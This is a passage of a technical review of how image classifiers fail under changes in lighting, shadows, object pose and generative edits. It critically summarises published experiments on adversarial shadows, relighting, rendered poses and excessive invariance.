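| 12 | As 11, with one half reversed | −100 to 97 | 13.6% | 47.0% | 46.8% |

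The first four rows are surprising because the attack is named after uneven light, yet the unevenness seems to add little to the damage, at least for gentle slopes. Mask 2 simplifies to $a = 50 + 10(x-y)/32$, which is almost the same everywhere, while Mask 4 rises from near zero in one corner to 100 in the opposite one. Both average about 50 and do about the same damage. Most of the loss therefore comes from subtracting about 70 steps of brightness from the whole picture.

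Subtracting the same amount from two pixels changes the ratio between their values, whereas dimming a lamp preserves it. For example, subtracting 70 from a bright pixel of 200 and a dark one of 60 leaves 130 and a value below zero, so the dark detail disappears. Dimming a lamp enough to bring the bright pixel down to 130 would leave the dark one at 39. The masks therefore destroy information that real dimming would keep, which makes them a harsher test than their smooth appearance suggests.

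At this weight, Mask 6 darkens the centre of the picture, where the object usually is, by about 202 of the 255 brightness steps. A wrong answer on a blacked-out object is not evidence of over-sensitivity. The striped masks are more interesting because Jain and colleagues judged that their images remain recognisable, though they report no test with viewers. The stripes resemble sunlight through a blind, but they are only about five pixels wide and fill a thumbnail with hard edges that are not part of any object.

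Multiplying the image by a smooth field would be closer to real light. Medical scans often contain such a field, called a bias field, which makes brightness vary gradually across the image. *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (2020) describes an attack that tunes a bias field to mislead chest X-ray classifiers while keeping the image realistic. These aims conflict because the field must vary locally to fool the network but remain smooth to look natural.

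### Shadows across traffic signs

A cast shadow has a sharp edge, which a smooth field lacks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, tested whether one sharp edge is enough to make a network misread a traffic sign. They darkened a triangle on the sign by multiplying its lightness $L$ in the Lab colour space by a factor $k$, leaving the two colour values unchanged. In 400 photographs of real shadows, the average $k$ was 0.43.

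The attack adjusts only six numbers, the coordinates of the triangle's three corners. It starts with a group of candidate triangles and repeatedly moves each one towards the positions found so far that leave the network least confident in the correct sign. With $k = 0.43$, it found a misleading triangle for 98.2% of American signs and 90.5% of German ones. Before the attack, the networks had been right on at least 99% of each set. Even at $k = 0.7$, which gives a much fainter shadow, the attack succeeded on 72.7% of the American signs and 66.7% of the German ones.

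These figures come from optimised search, and the paper gives no comparable figures for randomly placed shadows. Successful searches took an average of 91 tries on the American signs and 127 on the German ones, so an arbitrary shadow probably does much less harm. A simulation gives a better idea of how precise the position must be. Zhong and colleagues simulated a shadow drifting across a German 30 speed-limit sign as the sun moved. The network misread the sign for 2 minutes and 45 seconds, but read it correctly before and after. Across eight signs, the errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes.

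The simulated shadow roughly obeys the image-formation equation. Lab lightness follows perceived brightness, so multiplying it by 0.43 cuts the light from a white surface to about 13% and the light from a mid-grey one to about 18%. The equation requires these two percentages to be equal, and they are fairly close. The evidence for leaving the colour values unchanged is weaker. The team found that these values barely differed between shadow and light, with average ratios of 0.99 and 0.90. However, the paper's brightness cut-off of 120 implies a scale from 0 to 255, on which a colourless pixel usually has colour values of 128. On that scale, almost any muted colour would give ratios near 1.

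Tests with real shadows do not need this check. In an outdoor test, the researchers cast the chosen shadow on an American 25 mph sign and filmed it as the camera approached. The network misclassified the sign in all 220 frames and classified it as "35" in 95.9% of them. Indoors, under artificial light, it misclassified each of four signs in 95% to 100% of the frames. These tests are much stronger evidence than the simulation, although they cover very few signs. Outdoors, the researchers marked the sign by hand in every frame, so the result applies to the classifier and not to a complete driving system.

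If the network errs because it confuses shadow with paint, relying more on local comparisons should make it more resistant. In *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022) gave the network a fourth input channel beside red, green and blue. One version of this channel marks whether each pixel is brighter than a weighted average of its immediate neighbours. Dimming a whole patch by one factor changes that comparison only along the shadow's edge. On the German signs at $k = 0.43$, the attack failed on 76.6% of images with this channel and on 78.0% when the channel held a map of edges. It failed on 28.4% when the network was only retrained on random shadows. The training for the new networks also included shifted and rotated signs, so the extra channel may not account for all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues consider the result too weak for safety-critical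 use.

### Relighting a face

Light from a new direction changes the shading on a curved surface, and the way it changes depends on the surface's shape. To model this, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, replaced the single number $S$ with a shading function:

$$I = R \odot f(N, L)$$

Here $N$ holds the direction the face's surface points at each pixel, $L$ is a list of nine numbers describing the light from all directions, and $f$ computes the shading of a matt surface. The method estimates $N$ and $L$ from a photograph. For new lighting $L'$, it multiplies each pixel by $f(N,L')/f(N,L)$. The reflectance cancels, as the ratio test requires, so the method does not need to estimate how pale the skin is.

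Of the digital methods here, this one follows the physics of light most closely, whereas the Demiguise attack could change every pixel separately. The match is still imperfect because the shading function leaves out shine on the skin and the shadow of the nose on the cheek, and because the attack doesn't require the nine numbers to describe light that real lamps could produce.

A face recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers and compares faces by how similar their lists are. The attack changes the nine lighting numbers, each by at most $\varepsilon$, to make the relit face as unlike the original as possible to the network. The researchers measured the effect with AUC, the chance that two pictures of one person score as more similar than two pictures of different people. AUC is 1 for perfect recognition and 0.5 for guessing. They searched for the lighting changes using FaceNet,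 then tested the same pictures on two other networks. These are the results for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

| Lighting | FaceNet (attacked) | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.961 |
| Random, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | 0.993 | 0.926 | 0.942 |
| Random, $\varepsilon = 0.8$ | 0.951 | 0.877 | 0.884 |
| Searched, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.849 |
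| Searched, $\varepsilon = 0.8$ | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.733 |

The random rows are the kind of control that the ColorFool experiment lacked. Random draws use only half of the permitted change on average, while a search can push every number to its limit, so it is fairer to compare random light at 0.8 with searched light at 0.4. At those settings, FaceNet puts 4.9% of comparisons in the wrong order under random light and 10.5% under searched light, and an automatic measure of image quality rates the two sets about equally. So the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Searched lighting also does more harm than random lighting to the two networks that the attack did not use, though by a smaller margin.

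At the larger limits, the networks were most sensitive to light from below, possibly because few ordinary photographs show faces lit that way.

A physical test with one volunteer showed a much smaller effect than the simulation. Under the original light, the similarity between the volunteer's picture and a reference photograph was 0.71. The digital attack lowered it to 0.31, but when the researchers rephotographed the volunteer with a real lamp reproducing the simulated lighting, it fell only to 0.59. The real drop was about 30% of the predicted one, and a recognition system might still accept the match, depending on its threshold.

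### Tests with real lamps

The shadow and face experiments used lamps to reproduce failures that a search had already found. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) instead measured the effects of ordinary changes in light. They displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 pictures of the screen, with the ceiling lamps on or off and with many camera settings.

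With automatic exposure, switching the lamps changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points across four networks. Camera settings mattered far more. ResNet-50 correctly classified 86.3% of the original photographs. When they were photographed from a screen, it classified 32.2% correctly with automatic exposure and 80.1% with the best manual setting. Because a screen produces its own light, a ceiling lamp adds a reflection on top of the picture instead of multiplying the reflectance of the objects in it. Adding brightness is therefore physically correct here, as it was not for Jain and colleagues' masks. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographing a screen may miss how light interacts with solid objects.

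Printed pictures reflect light as ordinary surfaces do, but a low score on a lighting benchmark that uses them can be due largely to the printing. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) photographed 20 printed ImageNet pictures at five light levels and averaged the accuracy of 12 model configurations. With automatic exposure and the same lamp, average accuracy was 53.9% for small prints and 86.3% for larger ones. It was 28.4% on an earlier benchmark's photographs of the same 20 pictures.

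Yuan and colleagues also photographed scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog under reflected light, front light and back light. With automatic exposure, the networks' average accuracy was 62.5%. It rose to 97.9% when the team chose the best of 288 camera settings for each combination of object, light and network. Some of that gain is probably luck, since choosing the best setting requires knowing the right answer, and any of 118 ImageNet labels counted as "dog". Even so, the result suggests that most of the errors under automatic exposure could have been avoided by letting in a different amount of light, with the same object, lamp and network.

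## What do rendered and generated scenes reveal?

Someone who photographs scale models under real lamps can try a few hundred combinations of object, light and camera. A renderer, the graphics program used to make animated films and video games, can produce many thousands and record the exact settings of each. Researchers have used renderers to search for failures caused by pose, viewpoint, light and material. Others use generative networks, which make more natural pictures but offer less control over what changes. Researchers can also use rendered scenes to test the most obvious explanation for the failures, that the training photographs lacked such views.

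### How a search moves through a scene

A renderer $R$ takes a description of a scene and computes the picture that a camera would record:

$$x = R(V, T, B, C, L)$$

$V$ lists the corner points of the object's surface, $T$ holds its textures, $B$ is the background, $C$ describes the camera and $L$ describes the lights. A tester changes the object's pose by rotating and shifting the points in $V$ while keeping everything else fixed. The correct label doesn't change, because it is still the same object, provided people can still recognise it.

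An optimised search feeds the rendered picture to a classifier and adjusts the settings to make it fail. Let $\ell$ be a loss that gets smaller as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer, and let $s_i$ be one setting, such as an angle. If the renderer is differentiable, meaning that it can report how each pixel responds to a small change in $s_i$, the chain rule gives the direction in which to move:

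$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial s_i}$$

Standard renderers don't supply the second factor. The tester can instead render the scene twice, with the setting slightly raised and slightly lowered, and compare the losses:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{\ell(s_i + h/2) - \ell(s_i - h/2)}{h}$$

For a pose with six settings, this takes 12 renderings per step. The same method applied to the pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph would take more than 300,000 evaluations per step.

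*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of searching for poses that would produce a chosen wrong label. Random search succeeded in 78% of trials, the two-rendering method in 92%, and gradients from a differentiable renderer in 32%. The differentiable renderer produced cruder images, and the team warns against comparing its figure directly with the others. Random search did well partly because there were few settings to search, and partly because the targets were the wrong labels that random poses had already produced most often.

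### Invisible changes to a scene

In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested whether changes to a scene could fool a network while being as hard to see as a pixel attack. They rendered objects in 55 categories from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, and trained AlexNet and the 34-layer ResNet-34 to name them. A differentiable renderer let them adjust the direction of the surface at each pixel, the light arriving from each direction, and the way the material reflects it. They capped the change to any pixel value at 18 of the 255 brightness steps. These are the success rates on 233 pictures that both networks had classified correctly.

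| What the search could change | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Surface directions | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Light | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| Surface, light and material together | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The high success rate for changes to surface direction is weak evidence that networks fail on plausible images. The search can set a separate direction at each pixel, so it can wrinkle the surface almost as freely as a pixel attack can alter the image. Changes to light and material affect many pixels at once, and they succeed far less often.

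The team also used Blender, a more realistic renderer without gradients, to vary 14 settings for the lighting and the object's position, rotation and colour. This search fooled AlexNet on 14 of 102 pictures and ResNet-34 on 6. Pixel attacks with the same number of steps fooled them on 99 and 102, respectively.

These low rates show that a plausible change usually has to be visible before it causes an error. The networks may still fail under ordinary changes of light. The cap of 18 would exclude even the slightly brighter photograph described earlier, and the Blender search penalised visible change, though it had no fixed cap. Zeng and colleagues also chose the pictures on which the networks were most confident, which are probably the hardest to attack.

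Zeng and colleagues then searched for surface, light and material settings that would reproduce pictures altered by a pixel attack. When they rendered the best fits, AlexNet kept the wrong label in only 8 cases and usually returned to the right one. The test resembles the one proposed above for Demiguise images, and its result suggests that ordinary pixel attacks don't correspond to changes in a scene. But the search hardly brought the renderings any closer to the attacked pictures, so a better optimiser might have found a match.

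The separate settings also help diagnose a failure. For one object, rotation alone did little, but adding the rotation to a colour change reduced the network's performance by 26%. Testing colour and rotation one at a time would have missed this effect.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Alcorn and colleagues dropped the requirement that changes be hard to see. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models, kept the best 30, mostly vehicles and other things found on roads, and rendered them against a plain background. To check that Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, could recognise the renderings, they first tested it on upright views from all around each object. It classified 83.2% of these correctly, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs. When they then chose positions and rotations at random, it classified only 3.09% of the poses correctly for the median object.

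The claim that such networks misclassify 97% of an object's pose space depends heavily on how the team defined that space. The team sampled rotations uniformly, so fewer than 1% of the samples left a bus within 10 degrees of level in both pitch and roll. The object could also be far away, and only its centre had to lie within the frame. Alcorn and colleagues say that people can recognise many of the misclassified pictures, but also call classifying an arbitrary pose "an ill-posed task". The 97% therefore combines errors caused by over-sensitivity with errors on poses that few drivers will ever see and on some in which nobody could name the object. But overturned buses do exist, and the team matched some of the failures to real photographs from the internet.

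Tests that changed one setting at a time are more informative. The team started from 100 correctly classified poses per object and drew 100 new values for each setting. In the median case, a new pitch angle caused an error 83% of the time, a new roll angle 81% and a new yaw angle (turning the object about its vertical axis) 69%. The smallest rotations that caused an error were typically 8 to 10 degrees. A vehicle on a steep hill tilts by about 8 degrees, so rotations this small are much closer to plausible changes. But the starting poses came from the random draws, where correct answers are rare, so many were probably unusual and already close to a failure. Larger rotations might be needed to cause an error from an upright view.

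The median object also received 240 different wrong labels, counting only errors made with at least 70% confidence. Changing six pose settings can therefore produce hundreds of wrong labels, so the seven that Demiguise produced for one school bus are weaker evidence against a change of light than they seemed.

Alcorn and colleagues also report that almost all of the failures transferred to two other ImageNet classifiers. They tested 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on other photographs, misclassified 75.5% of the poses for the 13 objects it had also learned.

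The AlexNet figure is very weak evidence of transfer. The same paper reports that AlexNet misclassifies 99.67% of random poses, so choosing poses that had fooled Inception-v3 could hardly make AlexNet's performance worse. The wrong labels are better evidence that the networks share their mistakes. Out of 999 possible wrong labels, ResNet-50 gave the same one as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, and AlexNet did so in 10.1% of its errors.

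### Mapping whole regions

Mapping a network's scores across camera positions can show whether failed poses form a region or lie scattered among poses the network classifies correctly, which a list of failures doesn't reveal. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) drew such maps in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They rendered 100 shapes from ten classes, moved the camera around and above each in steps of 3 degrees, and recorded the score that each of four networks gave to the correct class. Each map took about 4,000 pictures.

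Some of the maps had holes, where a network recognised an object confidently over a wide range of angles but failed completely at a few angles in the middle. Hamdi and Ghanem call these holes semantic "traps". They are hard to detect with a few spot checks, because good scores at the surrounding angles make the angles inside seem safe. Inception-v3 had especially sharp traps.

A full map is practical only for a few settings. With 180 values for each of eight settings, it would need $180^8$ pictures, or about $10^{18}$. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore also grow a region outwards from one starting point. For a single angle $u$, their method surrounds an interval $[a,b]$ with a slightly wider one, $[A,B]$, and adjusts $a$ and $b$ to lower

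$$\int_A^B f(u)\,du - 2\int_a^b f(u)\,du$$

where $f(u)$ is the score for the correct class. This equals the total score in the surrounding margin minus the total score inside, so the interval tends to grow through good angles and stop where the score drops. With more settings the interval becomes a box, and the method estimates the integrals from the scores at the box's corners. This saves a great deal of rendering, but the expanding corners can step over a small trap.

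Each network's robustness score is the average size of these regions as a share of all the angles tested. The table compares this score with the network's error rate on ImageNet.

| Network | Robust share of angles | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| Inception-v3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

Inception-v3 has the lowest error and also the lowest robustness score. ResNet-50's lead is less certain, because the researchers kept only shapes to which ResNet-50 gave an average score of at least 0.1. This selection favoured ResNet-50, but it can't explain why Inception-v3 did worse than AlexNet. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) also treats failures as regions and uses gradients to learn a distribution of misleading viewpoints for each object.

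### Are the failed views missing from the training data?

Alcorn and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's lack of unusual poses may explain their results. Photographers rarely take pictures of buses from underneath, for example. They found some support for this explanation by comparing failed poses with the most similar training images. Hamdi and Ghanem averaged their maps over four networks and several cups, and found holes that the networks shared. They infer that ImageNet may lack cups photographed from those angles. A shared hole could also mean that the view gives any viewer little information, as when a cup seen from directly above looks like little more than a circle.

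In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested the missing-data explanation by controlling the training data completely. They rendered about half a million pictures of ShapeNet objects in 11 categories, each lit by one to four lamps. They drew the ten camera settings and each lamp's eleven settings evenly across fixed ranges. The test pictures came from the same ranges, so no kind of view was systematically missing from training.

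They then started from correctly classified pictures and searched within those ranges for a nearby failure. Their method, CMA-Search, is an evolution strategy that tries a group of nearby settings, keeps the most damaging ones and draws the next group around them. The table shows how often it succeeded with the camera and with the lamps. The accuracy column refers to random test pictures of objects the network had seen in training.

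| Network | Accuracy | Camera search succeeded | Light search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

The last three networks are vision transformers, and the first two are designed to tolerate sideways shifts. The ordinary ResNet-18 failed after the camera moved by an average of only 1.83% of its range. Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern in the camera positions of misclassified test pictures, so a tester who sorted the errors by camera angle would probably not find a group that anyone could describe.

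These results show that models can fail even on kinds of view that were present in training. The failures could still come from a shortage of examples within that range. Each object appeared in 1,000 pictures, but covering every combination of a high and a low value for the ten camera settings would take 1,024. The networks had also learned the task rather poorly, and the camera search tended to succeed more often on the less accurate ones, so many of the failures it found may be errors that are common throughout the range.

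Madan and colleagues' artificial data avoid the problem of poor accuracy. They trained small networks to separate points drawn from two cubes that don't overlap, a task easy enough for a simple decision tree. Networks with over 99% accuracy still misclassified points close to almost every point they classified correctly, until the training set became very large. The number of training points needed rose almost a hundredfold between 20 and 100 dimensions, and in 500 dimensions even ten million were not enough.

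Even there, robustness depends on the random starting weights as well as the amount of training data. The researchers retrained a network that had resisted the search, using the same number of newly drawn points, and the search then succeeded near only 8% of points. When they changed the starting weights instead, it succeeded near 99%.

Madan and colleagues favour a geometrical explanation, in which most points in a high-dimensional space lie close to the edge of the region their class occupies. In a 20-dimensional cube, for example, about 33% of the volume lies within 1% of the cube's width from a face, and in 100 dimensions about 87% does. A slightly misplaced learned boundary can then cause errors near most of the data.

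This explanation fits the cubes better than the rendered scenes. Moving a camera around a chair never turns it into another object, so the range of camera settings contains no true class boundary. The boundary would have to lie in the wider space of images, where the researchers acknowledge it is hard to define. They have good evidence that failures occur within the training range, but much weaker evidence about what causes them.

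### Changing a picture inside the network that generates it

Rendering requires a 3D model of every object, which is a serious limit on variety. A generative network can learn to draw hundreds of kinds of object from photographs alone. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, used BigGAN, which turns random numbers and a class name into a picture through a series of layers. Earlier layers tend to determine the objects and their shapes, and later ones colours, edges and textures. The method adds an adjustment $p_i$ to the output of each layer $g_i$:

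$$a_i = g_i(a_{i-1}) + \sigma_i \odot p_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the adjusted output and $\sigma_i$ measures how much each of its values normally varies, which puts the adjustments on a comparable scale. An optimiser changes the $p_i$ until the classifier gives a wrong label chosen in advance. It starts with a tight limit on the total size of the adjustments and gradually relaxes it. A person who didn't know the purpose of the experiment then judged whether the original label still applied, and the team discarded the pictures where it didn't.

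The team tested an ordinary ResNet-50, two versions adversarially trained against small pixel changes, and EfficientNet-B4, which was then the most accurate ImageNet classifier with public weights. The table shows the average size of the adjustment needed to fool each model, so higher numbers mean greater robustness. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
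|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| Adversarially trained, version 1 | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| Adversarially trained, version 2 | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

The paper's summary calls adversarial training against pixel changes "counterproductive", but this holds only for the first six layers. In those layers, the adversarially trained networks failed after adjustments about a third as large as those that made the ordinary ResNet-50 fail. In the other three columns, they were at least five times as robust as the ordinary network. Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine texture and rely more on large features, which may be unreliable in their own way. That would explain why it helps against changes to texture but hurts when the shape or setting changes.

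Some of the examples are hard to count as classifier failures. The optimiser got the network to classify a picture of a mountain tent as a Norwich terrier by flattening the mountains and adding what the researchers call a "suspiciously dog-shaped rock formation". The picture still shows a tent, and the human judge was right to keep the label. But when a classifier must give one answer, responding to a dog shape that the optimiser added isn't obviously a blind spot. A renderer that only moves the camera can't add such a shape.

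### Editing real photographs

Later methods start from a photograph and describe the change in words. *LANCE* (2023) uses a language model to rewrite the description of a test photograph, and a diffusion model to alter the photograph to match. A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise step by step. LANCE first works out how the diffusion model could have produced the original photograph, then repeats the process with the new description, so that most of the scene should stay the same. Because the language model proposes the changes, testers don't have to list every property that might matter, and the method can reveal weaknesses to changes that nobody thought to build into a renderer.

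A classifier needs only one label per picture, but a segmentation model must label every pixel, so an edit that moves an object's outline makes the existing labels wrong. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) designed Gen4Seg to avoid this in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*. It changes an object's colour or material only inside its known outline, or changes the weather or artistic style of the whole picture, while another network keeps the result consistent with the existing pixel labels. To change geometry, it shrinks or moves the object together with its labels and fills the gap with background.

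Yin and colleagues applied the procedure to two photograph collections, Pascal VOC and COCO-Stuff, and tested 13 segmentation models. They scored each model by mean intersection over union. For each class, this measure divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover together, then averages the results over classes. They also scored the models on pictures that had gone through the diffusion model unedited. The table shows the average over all 13 models.

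| Pictures | Pascal VOC | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 44.6 |
| Regenerated without an edit | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| New colour | 80.5 | 41.9 |
| New weather | 79.6 | 37.5 |
| New style | 76.2 | 35.6 |
| New material | 60.0 | 39.2 |

The regenerated pictures are a useful control because they show that the diffusion process alone lowers scores by only about a point. On Pascal VOC, new materials lower scores by 23 points and new colours by less than 3. On COCO-Stuff, however, new materials lower scores by under 5 points, and style changes have the largest effect. These results therefore don't show that segmentation models in general have a blind spot for material changes. The materials include wood, metal and stone, and many of Pascal VOC's 20 categories are animals. A stone horse is recognisable, but it is a statue, so some of these edits test whether a model correctly classifies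 an unusual member of a class.

The newest models in the test are open-vocabulary models, which accept class names in words instead of working from a fixed list. They kept 90% to 94% of their score under the appearance changes on Pascal VOC, compared with 81% to 86% for the convolutional models. Yin and colleagues found no such advantage when objects shrank or moved. Broad training on images and text may have made these models less dependent on an object's colour, but not on its size and position.

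### Control and realism

With a renderer, testers can measure in physical units how much change causes a failure. A rotation of 8 degrees means the same for any network, and another team can repeat it with another bus. Dunn and colleagues' average of 33 can be compared only with other figures in its column, and the change it measures may involve shape, colour and background at once. With text edits, a tester can name the change but has less control over its size and over what else changes in the picture.

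Generators offer more variety than renderers. Alcorn and colleagues rendered 30 objects on a plain background, and Madan and colleagues gave every object the same plain material. BigGAN covers ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Gen4Seg keeps the real surroundings of every object it recolours.

Yin and colleagues also compared the realism of the two approaches for street scenes in bad weather. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of pictures and is lower when the sets are more similar. Photographs edited with Gen4Seg scored 143 for rain and 137 for fog, whereas pictures from SHIFT, a driving simulator, scored 242 and 273. Part of this gap has little to do with the weather, because the reference pictures show real streets in normal conditions and Gen4Seg starts from photographs of real streets, while SHIFT builds its own.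 An edit that added hardly any fog would also score well, but a separate check confirmed that nearly all the edited pictures matched the description of the new weather.

For night scenes, the edited photographs scored 187, worse than the 154 of an older generative method. Yin and colleagues think diffusion models have difficulty changing brightness and light. A renderer would therefore be better for testing changes in lighting, and a generator for testing changes in weather or surroundings.

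Testers could also combine the two methods. If text edits suggest that a model depends on an object's material, a tester could render the same bus in painted metal, bare metal and wood, keeping the shape, camera and lighting fixed. Any drop in performance would then be due to the material rather than an accidental change to the bus's outline or the street behind it.

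## Which visible changes do models fail to notice?

A model is under-sensitive if it still answers "bus" after an edit replaces the bus with a lorry. Ordinary test sets are poor at revealing this failure because they rarely contain two photographs that differ only in the detail that decides the answer, so researchers have had to make such pairs themselves. Some used an optimiser to build pictures pixel by pixel, and others made edits that anyone could describe, such as adding a stripe to a shoe.

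### Changing a picture without changing the confidence

Balasubramanian and colleagues approached the problem through level sets. If $f_j(x)$ is a network's confidence, from 0 to 1, that picture $x$ shows class $j$, the level set for a confidence $p$ is

$$L(p,j)=\{x : f_j(x)=p\}$$

If the network assigns a goose photograph a confidence of 0.99 for "goose", this set contains every picture with exactly the same goose confidence, whatever the picture shows.

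Moving through the set requires changes that leave the confidence alone. The gradient $g$ lists how quickly the confidence rises as each pixel value rises. For a small change $v$,

$$f_j(x+v) = f_j(x) + g\cdot v + \text{terms of order } \|v\|^2$$

If $v$ is at right angles to $g$, the product $g\cdot v$ is zero and only the last terms remain. Halving the step divides these terms by about four. An ordinary attack moves along the gradient because that changes the confidence fastest, whereas the Level Set Traversal algorithm moves at right angles to the gradient.

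The algorithm starts from a source photograph, such as a goose, and heads for a target photograph, such as a terrier. In each round it computes the desired move, $d = x_{\text{target}} - x$, and subtracts the part that lies along the gradient:

$$v = d - \frac{g\cdot d}{\|g\|^2}\,g$$

For example, a picture with only two pixel values might have a gradient of $g = (3, 4)$ and a desired move of $d = (5, 0)$. Then $g\cdot d = 15$ and $\|g\|^2 = 25$, so the part of the move along the gradient is $0.6 \times (3,4) = (1.8, 2.4)$. Subtracting this from the desired move leaves the permitted move, $(3.2, -2.4)$, which brings the first value closer to the target but pushes the second away from it. The product of the permitted move and the gradient is $9.6 - 9.6 = 0$, as required.

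The gradient differs from place to place, so each round takes only 1% of the permitted move, here $(0.032, -0.024)$. The algorithm then adjusts each pixel value by up to 0.002 in the direction that raises the confidence, to offset any drop. It stops after 400 rounds, or earlier if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below its starting value.

An image with two pixel values can change in only two independent directions, and the constraint rules out one of them. In a 224 by 224 photograph, it rules out one of 150,528 directions, so it usually leaves nearly all of the desired change intact. If the constraint removed nothing, 400 steps that each covered 1% of the remaining gap between the two photographs would close about 98% of it.

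### From a goose to a terrier

This algorithm produced the terrier picture at the start of the report, which ResNet-50 confidently labels a goose. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated the test with about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five targets for each photograph. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the final pictures differed from their targets by a root-mean-square average of 0.008, or about two of the 255 brightness steps.

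That is close to the 0.0065 that Szegedy and colleagues measured for the first adversarial examples. The final picture is therefore much like an ordinary adversarial example made from the terrier photograph, with the network over-sensitive to a faint pattern. The network is also under-sensitive, because it misses the replacement of the whole animal in the goose photograph. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had already pointed out in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that the same picture can show both failures, depending on which original it is compared with.

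The algorithm also provides information about the pictures between a source photograph and its final picture. The team blended the two in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between them, and the confidence in the source class stayed high along the whole line. With ordinary targeted attacks, the confidence fell almost to zero in the middle of the line from a genuine photograph of a class to a picture altered to receive that label. The team also measured the confidence across triangles by blending a source photograph with two of its final pictures. DeiT-S in the table is a small vision transformer.

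| Network | Distance from target | Confidence in source photograph | Average along lines | Average over triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

High averages do not mean the network is wrong across the whole region. Blends near the goose photograph mostly show a goose, and in the middle of a triangle, three photographs overlap like a multiple exposure, so there is no clear right answer.

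Adversarial training made the targets harder to reach, leaving the final pictures about four times as far from them, and those for DeiT-S contained visible traces of the source. Balasubramanian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adversarial training worsens under-sensitivity, because high confidence extends over more of the triangles. This is true of ResNet-50, whose average confidence over the triangles rises from 57% to 94% of its confidence in the source photograph, but the share hardly changes for DeiT-S (80% to 78%).

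The experiment shows that a network can assign high confidence to "goose" when the picture looks nothing like a goose. A system that flags suspicious pictures by their low confidence would miss these. The experiment doesn't suggest that a network would call an ordinary photograph of a terrier a goose. The goose label depends on a faint pattern that the algorithm computes for one network, and lighting or a camera would not produce it. Extending the line even slightly beyond the final picture makes the confidence collapse.

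### What the class scores leave out

Jacobsen and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance, and they found a way to produce examples without a search. They built an invertible network, which turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers from which one can recover the picture exactly. The first 1,000 numbers, $z_s$, serve as the scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$. The researchers took $z_s$ from one photograph and $z_n$ from another, and ran the network backwards:

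$$x^* = F^{-1}(z_s, z_n)$$

The resulting image looks like the photograph that supplied the ignored numbers, but all 1,000 of its class scores are exactly those of the other photograph. The network was slightly more accurate than ResNet-18, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient-based search produced similar images for ResNet-152, an ordinary network, though the scores matched only approximately.

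Some different images must get the same scores, because 1,000 scores can't determine 150,528 pixel values. The result is striking because the images look close to natural and clearly show something else. Much of the information people use to tell objects apart must therefore have no effect on the classifier's scores.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute these blind spots partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every clue to it. If the neck alone identifies every goose in the training set, the network can ignore the feet. In a toy problem, they trained an invertible network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. It reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer. A second classifier, trained only on the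 outputs that the first had ignored, didn't have this weakness in the region they examined, so the missing information was available. The researchers say that a shortage of training data was not the cause. It is harder to establish whether the same explanation holds for photographs, because nobody can write down the true boundary between a goose and a dog.

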